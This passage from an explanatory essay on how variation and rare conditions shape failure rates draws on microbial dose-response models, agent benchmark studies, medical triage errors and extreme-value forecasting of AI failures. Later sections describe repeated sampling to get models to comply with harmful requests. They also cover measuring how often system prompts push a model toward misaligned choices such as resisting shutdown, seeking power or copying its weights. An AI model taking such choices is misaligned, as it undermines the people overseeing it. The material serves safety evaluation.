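One possible explanation is that parasites, being smaller, adjust to a new temperature faster than their hosts. When Krichel and colleagues added such a delay to their model, predicted infection rose, but never enough to reverse the sign of the predicted effect. They suspect the model omits something that happens inside each host, where variation might let parasites multiply faster. They also cite an experiment on the same species in which temperature fluctuations near 20 °C reduced parasite load, and they suggest regular daily swings may be easier for a host to anticipate. If so, two patterns of variation with the same mean and variance could have opposite effects.

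Ghosh, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Herbivore Immunity Exhibits a Biphasic Relationship with Plant Defense Toxin Concentrations*, measured both the response curve and the effect of variation in cabbage looper caterpillars, which they fed a plant toxin and then injected with bacteria. At fixed doses, survival rose from 18% with no toxin to 47% at 0.5 milligrams per gram of food, then fell to 27% at 1.0, 8% at 1.5 and 2% at 2.0. Other caterpillars got an average dose of 1.0, with diets switched every three days. Their survival was 19% when both diets contained 1.0, 32% when the dose alternated between 0.5 and 1.5, and 4% when it alternated between 0 and 2.0.

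So moderate variation seemed to help and large variation was nearly always fatal. Ghosh and colleagues report that the shape of the curve fully explains both changes in survival. A rough check is consistent with this. Averaging the fixed-dose results gives an expected survival of about 28% for moderate variation and 10% for large variation, both within the experiment's margins of error. But the check is not very precise, because those margins are wide (19% to 45% for the moderate group) and the two groups on a steady dose of 1.0 differed by eight percentage points.

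The caterpillars' immune measurements did not match the averaged curve. Moderate variation raised their blood cell counts by 28% compared with a steady dose, and allowing for the curve's shape often made the unexplained difference larger. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that one cause is a delay, since the enzymes that break down the toxin can take 12 hours to build up. Their method is useful beyond caterpillars because it treats the averaged curve as a baseline, and any clear departure from it suggests that the order or timing of the conditions matters, not just how often each occurs.

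### Tolerance limits and independent microbes

Microbiologists have two accounts of how a dose of microbes causes an infection, and they imply opposite effects of spread.

In one account, each person has a *tolerance limit* and becomes infected if the dose exceeds it. The idea goes back to the beginning of the twentieth century, according to *A dose and time response Markov model for the in-host dynamics*, a paper on inhaled bacteria. It assumes that microbes work together to overwhelm the body's defences. One person's response is a cut-off, but because people have different limits, the share of a population that becomes infected rises smoothly with the dose. Aliabadi, Rogak and colleagues (2011), in *Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission*, give a common version in which the logarithms of the limits follow a bell curve:

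P(d) = Φ((ln d − μ) / σ)

Here d is the dose, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the limit. The curve is convex up to the most common limit and concave beyond it. Suppose half of all people have limits below 10 microbes and σ is 0.5, so the most common limit is about 8. If everyone gets 2 microbes, 0.06% become infected. If half get none and the other half get 4, the average dose is the same, but 1.7% become infected, about 26 times as many.

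In the other account, each microbe has its own small chance r of starting an infection, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them succeeds is about e^(−rd), so

P(d) = 1 − e^(−rd)

This curve is concave everywhere. With r = 1, if everyone gets a dose of 1, 63% of people become infected. If half get 0 and half get 2, 86% of the second group become infected, which is 43% of everyone. Spread lowers the risk because more microbes reach people whom another microbe has already infected, where they cause no new infections.

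When infection is rare, almost no hits land on someone who is already infected, so the curve is nearly straight and spread makes almost no difference. If r is 0.001 instead of 1, a steady dose of 1 infects 999.5 people per million and alternating doses infect 999.0.

Variation in dose also makes no difference when the same person receives all the doses, even though the curve is concave. Someone who receives no microbes on Monday and two on Tuesday has the same total risk as someone who receives one each day, because e^(−r) × e^(−r) = e^(−2r).

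Researchers have moved towards the view that a single microbe can cause an infection. *Advancing risk assessment*, a paper on *Listeria* bacteria, reports that researchers consider models that allow this more realistic than models with a minimum infectious dose, and *Multilevel model for airborne transmission of foot-and-mouth disease applied to Swedish livestock* reports that many regard minimum-dose models as obsolete. But the foot-and-mouth paper also separates the question of whether one microbe can be enough from an easily confused one, whether microbes make each other more dangerous. One microbe could be enough to cause an infection even if microbes do make each other more dangerous.

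*The Effect of Ongoing Exposure Dynamics in Dose Response Relationships* (Pujol, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which any microbe has some chance of starting an infection, but immune defences get used up in killing microbes and take time to recover. A microbe that arrives with many others therefore faces weaker defences than one that arrives alone. The risk per microbe rises with the dose, which makes the dose-response curve convex at low doses without any fixed limit.

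Two models can agree where failures are common and still differ greatly where they are rare. Pujol and colleagues fitted the depletion model and the independent-microbe formula to an experiment in which 32 infants each received one dose of poliovirus. For a dose of 65, both models put the risk of infection at about 45%. For a dose of 16, the independent formula gives 14% and the depletion model gives essentially zero. The data don't show which is right. None of the six infants who got doses of 42 or less became infected, which favours the depletion model, but the independent formula gives that result a 29% chance.

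Timing better distinguishes the depletion model from independent action. In the depletion model, 90 polioviruses cause infection 82% of the time when they arrive over one hour, 18% over ten hours, and 0.01% over 50 hours. If microbes act independently, timing doesn't change the risk. The effect could be much weaker than in the polio example, because it depends on how fast defences recover. For the gut parasite *Cryptosporidium*, Pujol and colleagues found two settings of their model that fitted the single-dose data about equally well. Spreading one dose over 50 occasions in five days cut the risk from 75% to 11% with one setting, but only from 74% to 60% with the other. They concluded that researchers need experiments that give the same total dose on different schedules, and found almost no existing data of that kind.

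A measured curve is also hard to interpret because it combines many individuals. In *Unveiling Time in Dose-Response Models to Infer Host Susceptibility to Pathogens*, Pessoa, Souto-Maior and colleagues (2014) injected groups of 50 fruit flies with increasing doses of a virus. The independent formula, with one value of r, fitted the results for ordinary flies well. Flies carrying a protective bacterium had a shallower curve, which Pessoa and colleagues explained by differences in how much protection each fly got. A shallow curve for a population therefore doesn't show that each individual's risk rises slowly with dose.

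### Taleb's measure of fragility

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, defines fragility by the shape of the response. In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb calls something fragile if the harm to it grows faster than the size of the shock, so that one large stone does more damage than the same weight of pebbles. Such a thing suffers from variation by Jensen's inequality. "Antifragile" is Taleb's word for things that bend the other way and gain from variation. (Taleb usually describes the curve of benefits, where fragility is concave, but in terms of harm it is convex.)

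One can test for fragility by comparing the harm at a given stress with the average of the harms a little above and a little below it. On the S-shaped curve, the average of the harms at stresses of 0 and 4 is 9 percentage points higher than the harm at 2, so the system is fragile at 2. This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing how likely each level of stress is, which nobody knows very well for rare events.

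At a stress of 8, however, the same comparison gives minus 9 points. Variation lowers the system's average failure rate there, but only because the system already fails 95% of the time. The test measures sensitivity to spread around one level of stress, so a developer who wants to know how dangerous a system is also needs its failure rate. The size of the step matters too. At a stress of 2, a step of 2 shows harm rising for this system, but it would show no change for a system with a fixed cut-off at 10.

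Taleb says his approach applies only when one can quantify both the dose and the response. For many AI failures, the response can be measured, at least as a failure rate, but there is no dose because the trigger is not a level on a scale, so a deployment can be called "fragile" only as a metaphor.

### Which AI failures accumulate

Unlike a caterpillar, a deployed model normally starts each new session in the same state, whatever happened in the last one, because its weights stay fixed. Averaging the response curve over the mix of sessions should therefore give the right failure rate, unless the product saves notes between sessions. But within a session, the model's earlier output, error messages and tool results remain in its context (the text it can draw on when it answers), so the order and duration of conditions can matter.

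Slips that are equally likely at every step resemble independent microbes. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the wrong file at each step. About 200 in a million 200-step tasks will go wrong. If half the tasks have 400 steps and the rest are trivial, the overall rate is almost the same. Variation in task length would noticeably reduce expected harm only if failures were common and the first one ruined the whole task, so that later ones did no extra damage. If each deletion destroys a different file, expected harm is exactly proportional to the number of steps, so varying task length around the same average doesn't change it.

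Other failures probably become more likely as a task goes on. For example, an early mistake can stay in the context and the agent can base later work on it, or an instruction can get lost among thousands of lines of output. If the chance of failure at each step is proportional to the number of steps before it, the total risk grows with the square of the task's length. Replacing 200-step tasks with an even mix of 400-step and trivial ones then doubles the number of failures, even when failures are very rare.

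It is unclear how common such build-up is. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained most of the variation in a reply's position on the assistant axis, which leaves at most about half for everything else, including the earlier conversation. This is a small hint that build-up may be limited, but the axis is only one measure, and the result is weak evidence about an agent that works for hours on its own.

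The clearest convex case is a failure that requires several stresses at once. The office assistant fails only when its three stresses coincide, and then half the time. If every task has exactly one of them, nothing fails. If a third of tasks have all three and the rest have none, the average is still one stress per task, but a sixth of tasks fail because the stresses cluster.

Developers could tell these kinds of failure apart with experiments like the ones Pujol and colleagues wanted for microbes. The simplest is to give an agent the same total work in one long session or several fresh ones. If slips are independent, the number of failures should be the same, but if they build up, shorter sessions should have fewer. This comparison is imperfect because a fresh session also loses information that the agent may need, and the later parts of a job may be harder anyway. A better version would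 insert an identical test step after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps of other work, and compare how often the agent fails it. Clearing the context just before the test step in some runs would show whether the build-up is in the context or somewhere else, such as a disk filling up.

Developers can test whether two coinciding stresses make each other worse by trying each alone and then both together. If one causes failure 1% of the time and the other 2%, and they act independently, the combination should fail about 3% of the time. A rate of 20% would mean that they make each other worse. Testing only pairs can miss failures that need more than two stresses. In the office assistant example, no two of the three stresses cause failures together, so a developer who tested only pairs would miss the failures that occur when all three coincide.

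Rare failures give little data at ordinary levels of stress. Testing at high stress, where failures are common, and extending the curve downwards is unreliable. In the polio data, two models that agreed on a 45% risk at one dose gave risks of 14% and almost zero at a quarter of that dose. Testing different schedules and combinations of stress is more informative than running extra trials at a single high level, because the competing accounts make different predictions about them even where failures are common enough to count.

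## Failure rates and stakes that differ from one condition to the next

Two systems can have the same average failure rate but fail in different patterns. Suppose a *steady* system fails 0.1% of the time under every deployment condition, while a *patchy* one fails 10% of the time in 1% of conditions and never in the others. Across many conditions, both average one failure per 1,000 uses. Rare-trigger failures are an extreme form of patchiness. The office assistant, for example, has a 50% chance of deleting the wrong files on one task in a million and no chance of doing so on the rest.

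### Fresh conditions and repeated ones

If each of 1,000 uses happens under a new, randomly chosen condition, the two systems are impossible to tell apart. Each use of the patchy system has a 1% chance of meeting a bad condition and, if it does, a 10% chance of failing. Its overall chance of failing is therefore 0.1% per use, the same as the steady system's. For both, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%.

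Suppose a customer runs the same job 1,000 times under one unchanging condition. With the steady system, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%. With the patchy system it is about 1%, because 99% of customers never see a failure and the other 1% see about 100 each. The average is still one failure per customer.

Most real use is somewhere in between. The table divides 1,000 uses of the patchy system among different numbers of conditions.

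| Different conditions | Uses under each | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 48% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 |

More variety in deployment conditions makes at least one failure more likely, but it doesn't change the average number of failures. If every failure does the same amount of harm, expected harm stays the same. If the first failure does all the damage, as when an assistant publishes a secret, going from one condition to 1,000 multiplies expected harm by about 63. Variety can also reduce harm, because 100 customers who each lose one file may cope better than one customer who loses 100 files.

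The general reason is Jensen's inequality. Let p be the failure probability under a condition, and let E stand for the average over conditions. The chance of getting through k uses without a failure is (1 − E[p])^k if every use meets a fresh condition, and E[(1 − p)^k] if all k uses share one. As a function of p, (1 − p)^k is convex, so

E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (1 − E[p])^k

The two sides are equal when k is 1 or when p is the same everywhere. Staying with one condition therefore never raises the chance of at least one failure, and it lowers that chance whenever failure rates differ between conditions and k is more than 1.

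The same arithmetic applies to successes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. The average alone would imply a 4% chance that three attempts at one task all succeed and a 73% chance that at least one does. The true figures are 13% and 61%. Repeated attempts at one task tend to turn out alike, so they give less information about the average than attempts at different tasks would. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks made the average look about three times as precise as it was.

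Repeated use under one condition does provide strong evidence about that condition. After 100 uses without a failure, the steady system still has a 0.1% chance of failing next time. For the patchy system the chance is about one in 37 million, because a bad condition would almost certainly have caused a failure by then. If the customer switches to a new condition, the patchy system's risk returns to 0.1%. When failures are patchy, a long clean record in narrow use is therefore good evidence of safety, but moving to more varied use gives up most of that protection. The evidence also applies only while the condition stays the same in every way that matters, and a customer who runs the same job every hour may not notice that the storage service has changed.

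### How uneven current agents are

Repeated runs of AI agents look much more like the patchy system than the steady one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. The model passed 19.3% of the runs. If every task had that pass rate, it would pass about 66% of the tasks at least once and 0.03% of them all five times. Instead, it passed 28% at least once and 13.8% every time. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for the rest. That split is uncertain, though. In the first set of runs, 25% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail, but 46% did so when they reran 50 of the tasks with the same settings.

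Models also differ in how uneven they are. *Bank-World* (2026) gave several models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the models Grok and Sol each had five tasks that they never passed. But Sol passed eight tasks on every attempt, while Grok passed only one that reliably. For a user who can retry until something works, the two are about equally good, but for a user who needs every run to work, Sol is much better. (Eight attempts can't show that a task is impossible. A model that succeeds one time in ten fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.)

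Some failures recur however often the user retries. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, includes 18 tasks labelled "divert". Of 13 agents, 11 failed each of these tasks at least once in three attempts, and one of the 11, GLM-5.3-Flash, failed all 18 on every attempt. An agent like this can score well on consistency, because Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails at the same task. By that definition, a system that always fails under the same one condition in 1,000 is perfectly consistent.

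Training can raise a model's average success rate without fixing the conditions where it does worst. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five areas they tested. Yet the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, which suggests the training mostly made it more reliable at tasks it could already do. In banking, where the average rose most, 28 of 104 tasks had a lower success rate than before.

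These are all common failures on hard tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about rare failures. Anthropic's security incidents, the one good comparison for rare failures, are far more uneven than any of these results.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

When failure rates vary a great deal, the average over many conditions can follow a different law from any single condition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked this out for repeated attempts at the same prompts. If one attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is

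(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

which falls exponentially with k. Researchers had found, however, that the average over many prompts falls much more slowly, as a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in k divides the remaining failures by the same factor.

The explanation is in the prompts whose success rates are close to zero. Suppose that for small p, the density of prompts with success rate p is about C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. A value of b below one means that prompts pile up near zero. For large k, only small values of p matter, so the average chance that all k attempts fail is

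∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C ∫ p^(b − 1) e^(−pk) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where f is the density. The last step substitutes u = pk, which takes a factor of k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the integral of u^(b − 1) e^(−u), a constant that mathematicians call Γ(b).

After k attempts, nearly every prompt with a success rate well above 1/k has succeeded at least once. The remaining prompts mostly have rates around 1/k or lower, and their share of all prompts shrinks only as k^(−b). For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of 1,000 straight failures is one in 1,001, compared with one in 2^1,000 if every prompt had a success rate of one half.

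Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average failure rate can follow a power law only if the success rates are concentrated near zero in this way. Their theorems use the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the average failure rate when the failure rate is small. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a later paper on using a fixed budget of attempts, derives the same law.

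They checked the explanation on two data sets. In the first, small language models called Pythia attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. The second came from an earlier study that tried up to 10,000 times per prompt to get well-known models to comply with 159 harmful requests. In the second set, a successful attempt is a failure of the model's safety training, and p is the prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives the unwanted response in a single attempt.

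Each problem and each prompt followed its own exponential curve, as expected. The averages followed power laws, with b between 0.19 and 0.37 for the mathematics problems and between 0.26 and 0.49 for the harmful requests. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve what is left. The curve fitted to the largest Pythia model puts its average success rate on a single attempt at 1.6%, with 27% of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If every problem had a success rate of 1.6%, fewer than one in ten million would still be unsolved by then.

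One model, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, was an exception: the average success rate of harmful requests rose faster than any power law allows. All 159 prompts got a harmful reply within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise. A power law can therefore be a mildly good sign for safety, since it means some requests take many attempts to succeed.

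There are reasons for caution about these results. For the harmful requests, attempts on each prompt ran in batches of 60 and stopped once one succeeded, so they weren't fully independent, although Schaeffer and colleagues expect this to make little difference. Ten thousand attempts also can't measure success rates much below one in 10,000, which matter most for the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come partly from benchmarks being designed to cover a range of difficulty, and partly from researchers' interest in neat power laws, so real deployments might not show it.

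If they do, first failures would keep turning up for a long time. Suppose every customer repeats one job of their own at a constant rate, failure rates across jobs pile up near zero, and b is 0.3. Of the customers who have had no failure after one year, about half would still have had none after ten. The other half would meet their first failure after a year or more of clean use, even if nothing about the system or their job had changed. With a fresh job for each use, failures would simply continue at the average rate. (How the largest elicitation probability grows as a system meets more prompts is a separate question.)

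### When the stakes differ too

So far every failure has cost the same. If the harm from a failure also varies between conditions, the average harm per use is

average of (p × h) = average p × average h + covariance of p and h

where h is the harm that a failure would do under that condition. The *covariance* is the average of (p − average p) × (h − average h). It is positive if failures are more likely where the stakes are high, and negative if they are more likely where the stakes are low.

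The covariance can be far larger than the product of the average failure rate and the average stake. Suppose a system handles a million tasks and fails in 1,000 of them. A failure costs $10,000 in 1% of the tasks and nothing in the rest, so the average stake is $100 per task. If failures are unrelated to the stakes, about ten of them fall on the high-stakes tasks, and the total harm is about $100,000. If all 1,000 failures fall on the high-stakes tasks, the harm is $10 million, or 100 times as much. That is $10 per task, of which 10 cents is the product of the averages and $9.90 is the covariance. If all the failures fall on the other tasks, the covariance is minus 10 cents and there is no harm.

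A test that counts failures gives the same result in all three cases. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes current benchmarks for recording the share of correct answers but not how bad the wrong ones are.

Medical advice is one of the few areas where researchers have measured failure rates separately for high and low stakes. The most worrying error is *under-triage*, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots each gave 150 responses about respiratory problems, 50 of them in high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases and 3% of the others. The figures were 16% and 6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 22% and 9% for Grok 4.1. If only errors in high-risk cases cause harm, the expected harm is about 1.7 times what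 one would estimate from the overall error rate. The gap is partly due to the measure, since a patient who needs no care cannot be under-triaged. The error counts are also small, with only four high-risk errors for ChatGPT-5.5.

An average failure rate can also hide differences among cases with similarly high stakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The product handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it sent some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours rather than to an emergency department.

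The covariance can also be negative, with failures less common where the stakes are higher. The system in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent cases that still needed a doctor. Its developers had set limits of 5% for the urgent cases and 15% for the others, and it exceeded both. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised emergencies well and more often confused routine appointments with watching and waiting at home. A review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, describes a study in which a tool under-triaged 11% of assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms.

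The sign of the covariance therefore seems to depend on the product and the test cases, and assuming it is zero is unjustified. It can also change with use. If people come to trust an assistant on routine work and then give it higher-stakes work that it handles worse, the covariance rises, and expected harm can grow much faster than the number of failures.

### Why users may meet more errors than an average suggests

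The share of use that each condition receives matters in the same way as the stakes. The economist Joshua Gans studied this for AI systems that do very well on one task and badly on a similar one, which people often call *jagged intelligence*. The model in Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes four main assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
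- The correct answer wanders randomly along the line (a *Brownian motion*), so answers to distant tasks tend to differ more.
- The AI knows the correct answer at points scattered at random along the line (a *Poisson process*), and makes the best possible estimate between them.
- Users' tasks fall evenly along the line, and users can't see where the known points are.

The expected squared error in a gap of length X between two known points is zero at the ends, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. Longer gaps have larger errors and contain more tasks.

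Gans compares this to a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they are on, weighted by distance, is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. The average gap that users experience is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 metres, so CV is 0.6 and the factor is 1.36. When known points fall at random, CV is 1, and users experience twice the error that averaging over gaps would give.

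An average misleads here when it gives every gap equal weight, as in a benchmark with one question per topic regardless of how much people use each topic. Sampling tasks in proportion to real use removes the discrepancy, which is another reason to weight failure rates by q(c), the share of uses under each condition.

Gans stresses that a larger AI system, with more known points, has smaller errors but the same relative unevenness. If the density of known points doubles, the average gap halves and the factor is still 2. That could explain why surprising failures persist as average scores improve. However, the same formulas imply that large errors quickly become rare. If users can tolerate three times the current average error, 3.8% of tasks exceed that limit at first, but only 0.09% do after the density doubles. This 40-fold drop depends on the known points being scattered at random with the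 same density everywhere, which makes very long gaps rare. Gans notes that coverage in practice varies from area to area, which can leave some areas hard even for large systems.

The assumption about users is probably the weakest. AI systems tend to have more training data on subjects that people write about a lot, and people probably also ask about those subjects more. Use would then concentrate where gaps are short, and users could encounter fewer errors than the average over gaps suggests. In that case, moving from popular tasks to more varied ones would raise the failure rate, because more tasks would fall in the long gaps. Users who can tell where the long gaps are might avoid them, but the triggers of rare failures are usually hard to see in advance.

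## How the worst case grows with use, and what tests miss

The more conditions a system is deployed under, the worse the worst of them is likely to be, even if the average failure rate stays the same. A deployment of a million uses will therefore probably include worse conditions than a test of 1,000 uses drawn from the same distribution. How much worse depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.

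Suppose each condition puts some stress on the system, and n conditions arise independently. Let Q(n) be the stress that one condition in n exceeds. The largest of the n stresses is above Q(n) with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

which is about 63% when n is large, so Q(n) is a fair guide to the maximum. If document lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 pages and a standard deviation of 12.5, the longest of 1,000 documents has about 239 pages and the longest of a million about 259. An assistant that breaks down above 250 pages would probably handle the whole first batch, but it would fail on about 32 documents in the second.

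The table gives Q(n) for tails of different shapes.

| Distribution of stress | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Exponential with a mean of 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Power law (the share above x is 1/x²) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each hundredfold increase in n adds less to the bell curve's maximum than the one before. It always adds 4.6 to the exponential maximum, and it multiplies the power-law maximum by ten.

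Only new conditions count as draws, so a customer who runs one unchanging job a million times has made only one draw. More varied use can therefore raise the worst case both by adding draws and by widening the distribution they come from. In the document example, going from 1,000 documents to a million adds about 21 pages to the longest one, and then widening the spread by a quarter adds another 15.

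The worst conditions can account for nearly all of the expected harm, as the office assistant's one task in a million does. A test that never includes that task gives an estimate of zero. The cost per failure can also have a long tail. If the share of failures that cost more than x dollars falls as 1/x^0.8, the average cost tends to keep rising as failures accumulate, and ten times as many failures typically cost about 18 times as much in total. Real losses have an upper limit, but this pattern could hold over most of the range that a developer cares about.

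*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem is that if the largest of n independent draws, shifted and stretched to a standard scale, has a distribution that settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape is one of three. Tails that thin out fast enough, including those of the bell curve and the exponential distribution, lead to the *Gumbel* form, in which the chance that the maximum is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Power-law tails lead to the *Fréchet* form, exp(−x^(−α)) for positive x, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Distributions that run up against a fixed upper limit, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, lead to the *reverse Weibull* form, exp(−(−x)^α) for negative x. The theorem allows one to extrapolate a tail without modelling the rest of the distribution, as long as the sample reaches far enough into the tail and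 one picks the right form.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied this theory to failures that a small test had not yet produced. They began with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the failure. This probability shows how close a query came to producing the failure, which a single reply does not, so a thousand queries that all drew refusals can still reveal a trend. The probability can be measured by sampling many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, it is quicker to multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in it.

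Next, they turned each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a billion has a score of −3.0, one in a thousand has −1.9, and one half has 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so extrapolating the score can never give a probability above 1.

If the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type, then far enough out the share S of queries that score above ψ should roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

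log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest scores in a test of m queries, set S to i/m for the i-th highest, and fitted a and b by least squares. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solved for the score:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

which converts back to a probability of exp(−e^(−Q)).

The line has a simple meaning in terms of probabilities. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the line puts the one-in-100 query at a probability of 10^−8 and the one-in-1,000 query at 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 2,400, and the worst of 10 million about 1 in 80. None of the 1,000 test queries was at all likely to produce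 a failure. (The power laws from repeated attempts depend on the lowest elicitation probabilities, while these forecasts depend on the highest.)

The argument for the Gumbel form is fairly loose. Picking the worst of n queries is a little like optimising for n steps, and language models' prediction errors tend to fall along a similar curve with longer training. Whether to trust the method therefore depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

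In their main test, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 questions meant to draw out a particular piece of dangerous information. They then measured how likely each question was to draw one exact harmful sentence from two 2024 Claude models and their base versions.

Forecasts made from 900 queries for a deployment of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes in the study, 72% of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a fairly small error here, since the true values differed by dozens of powers of ten. But some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

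For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all of the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. The bell curve underestimated the true maximum 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. Wu and Hilton's bell-curve predictions had failed in a similar way, and in both cases the bulk of the distribution did not predict its extremes well.

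The difference was larger in forecasts of the share of queries that would exceed a set danger level, such as a 50% chance of giving away a key word. When the true share was less than one query per test set, the straight line was typically off by a factor of about six, and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand. A modest error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in the forecast of how often queries exceed a fixed level.

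Whether a model produces one exact sentence is a narrow measure of harm, so an additional, smaller test counted any reply containing a key term. It used 10,000 queries per topic and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an inexpensive model. In some cases, no test query produced the term more than half the time, but a later query did. The forecasts predicted this three times out of four.

### A hundred thousand system prompts

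A second experiment is closer to ordinary variation in deployment. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company uses to set up a model for its own product. The prompts covered 21 fields such as sales and medicine, 15 tones from patient to authoritative, and several levels of detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions under these prompts. One option in each question was misaligned, such as seeking power, resisting a shutdown, or copying the model's weights to another location.

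For each question, the experiment changed only the product around the model and used no adversarial prompts, so it directly tests how variety in deployment affects behaviour. The highest probability of a misaligned answer cannot fall as system prompts are added, so the informative result is how well a small sample predicts the rise. Forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000 were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of a misaligned answer above 50% were harder to forecast. The average error on them was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve, a much smaller advantage.

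Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work. Their experiment also measured the worst prompt rather than the average one. Using a thousand randomly chosen system prompts instead of one makes it more likely that some are bad, but it doesn't change the expected rate of misaligned answers.

All of these forecasts assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues split each pool of queries into a test set and a deployment set. It stops being true when customers bring new kinds of work or attackers adapt to the model. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, whereas a developer who tests a few thousand queries may serve billions. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past traffic or a small trial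 release, and monitoring the highest elicitation probability after launch, which would let developers refit the line as use changes.

### Why the forecast is usually too high

The forecast has systematic errors even when test and deployment share a distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives a formula that splits the forecast error into parts.

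Part of the forecast error comes from random scatter in the ten highest scores. This scatter makes the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches a share of one in 100,000 at a higher score. The forecast is therefore too high on average, even if the true tail is perfectly straight. When forecasting from 1,000 uses to 100,000, the average forecast would be about right for 460,000 uses, 4.6 times as many as intended. For a thousandfold extrapolation, it would be about right for almost ten times as many uses as intended. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.

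A second part of the excess comes from curvature. The straight line overshoots further if the tail of the scores thins out faster than an exponential, and comes out lower if the tail thins out more slowly, which can cancel some of the excess.

On the whole these errors are on the safe side. The dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare group of inputs that fail often and the test happens to include none of them. If the group makes up a share ε of uses, the chance that it is missing from m tests but present in N uses is

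(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

A group that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 tests. In 100,000 uses, it appears about ten times on average, and the chance that it doesn't appear at all is about 1 in 22,000. So roughly nine times in ten, the developer fits the line without data from the group and then deploys the system to users who belong to it.

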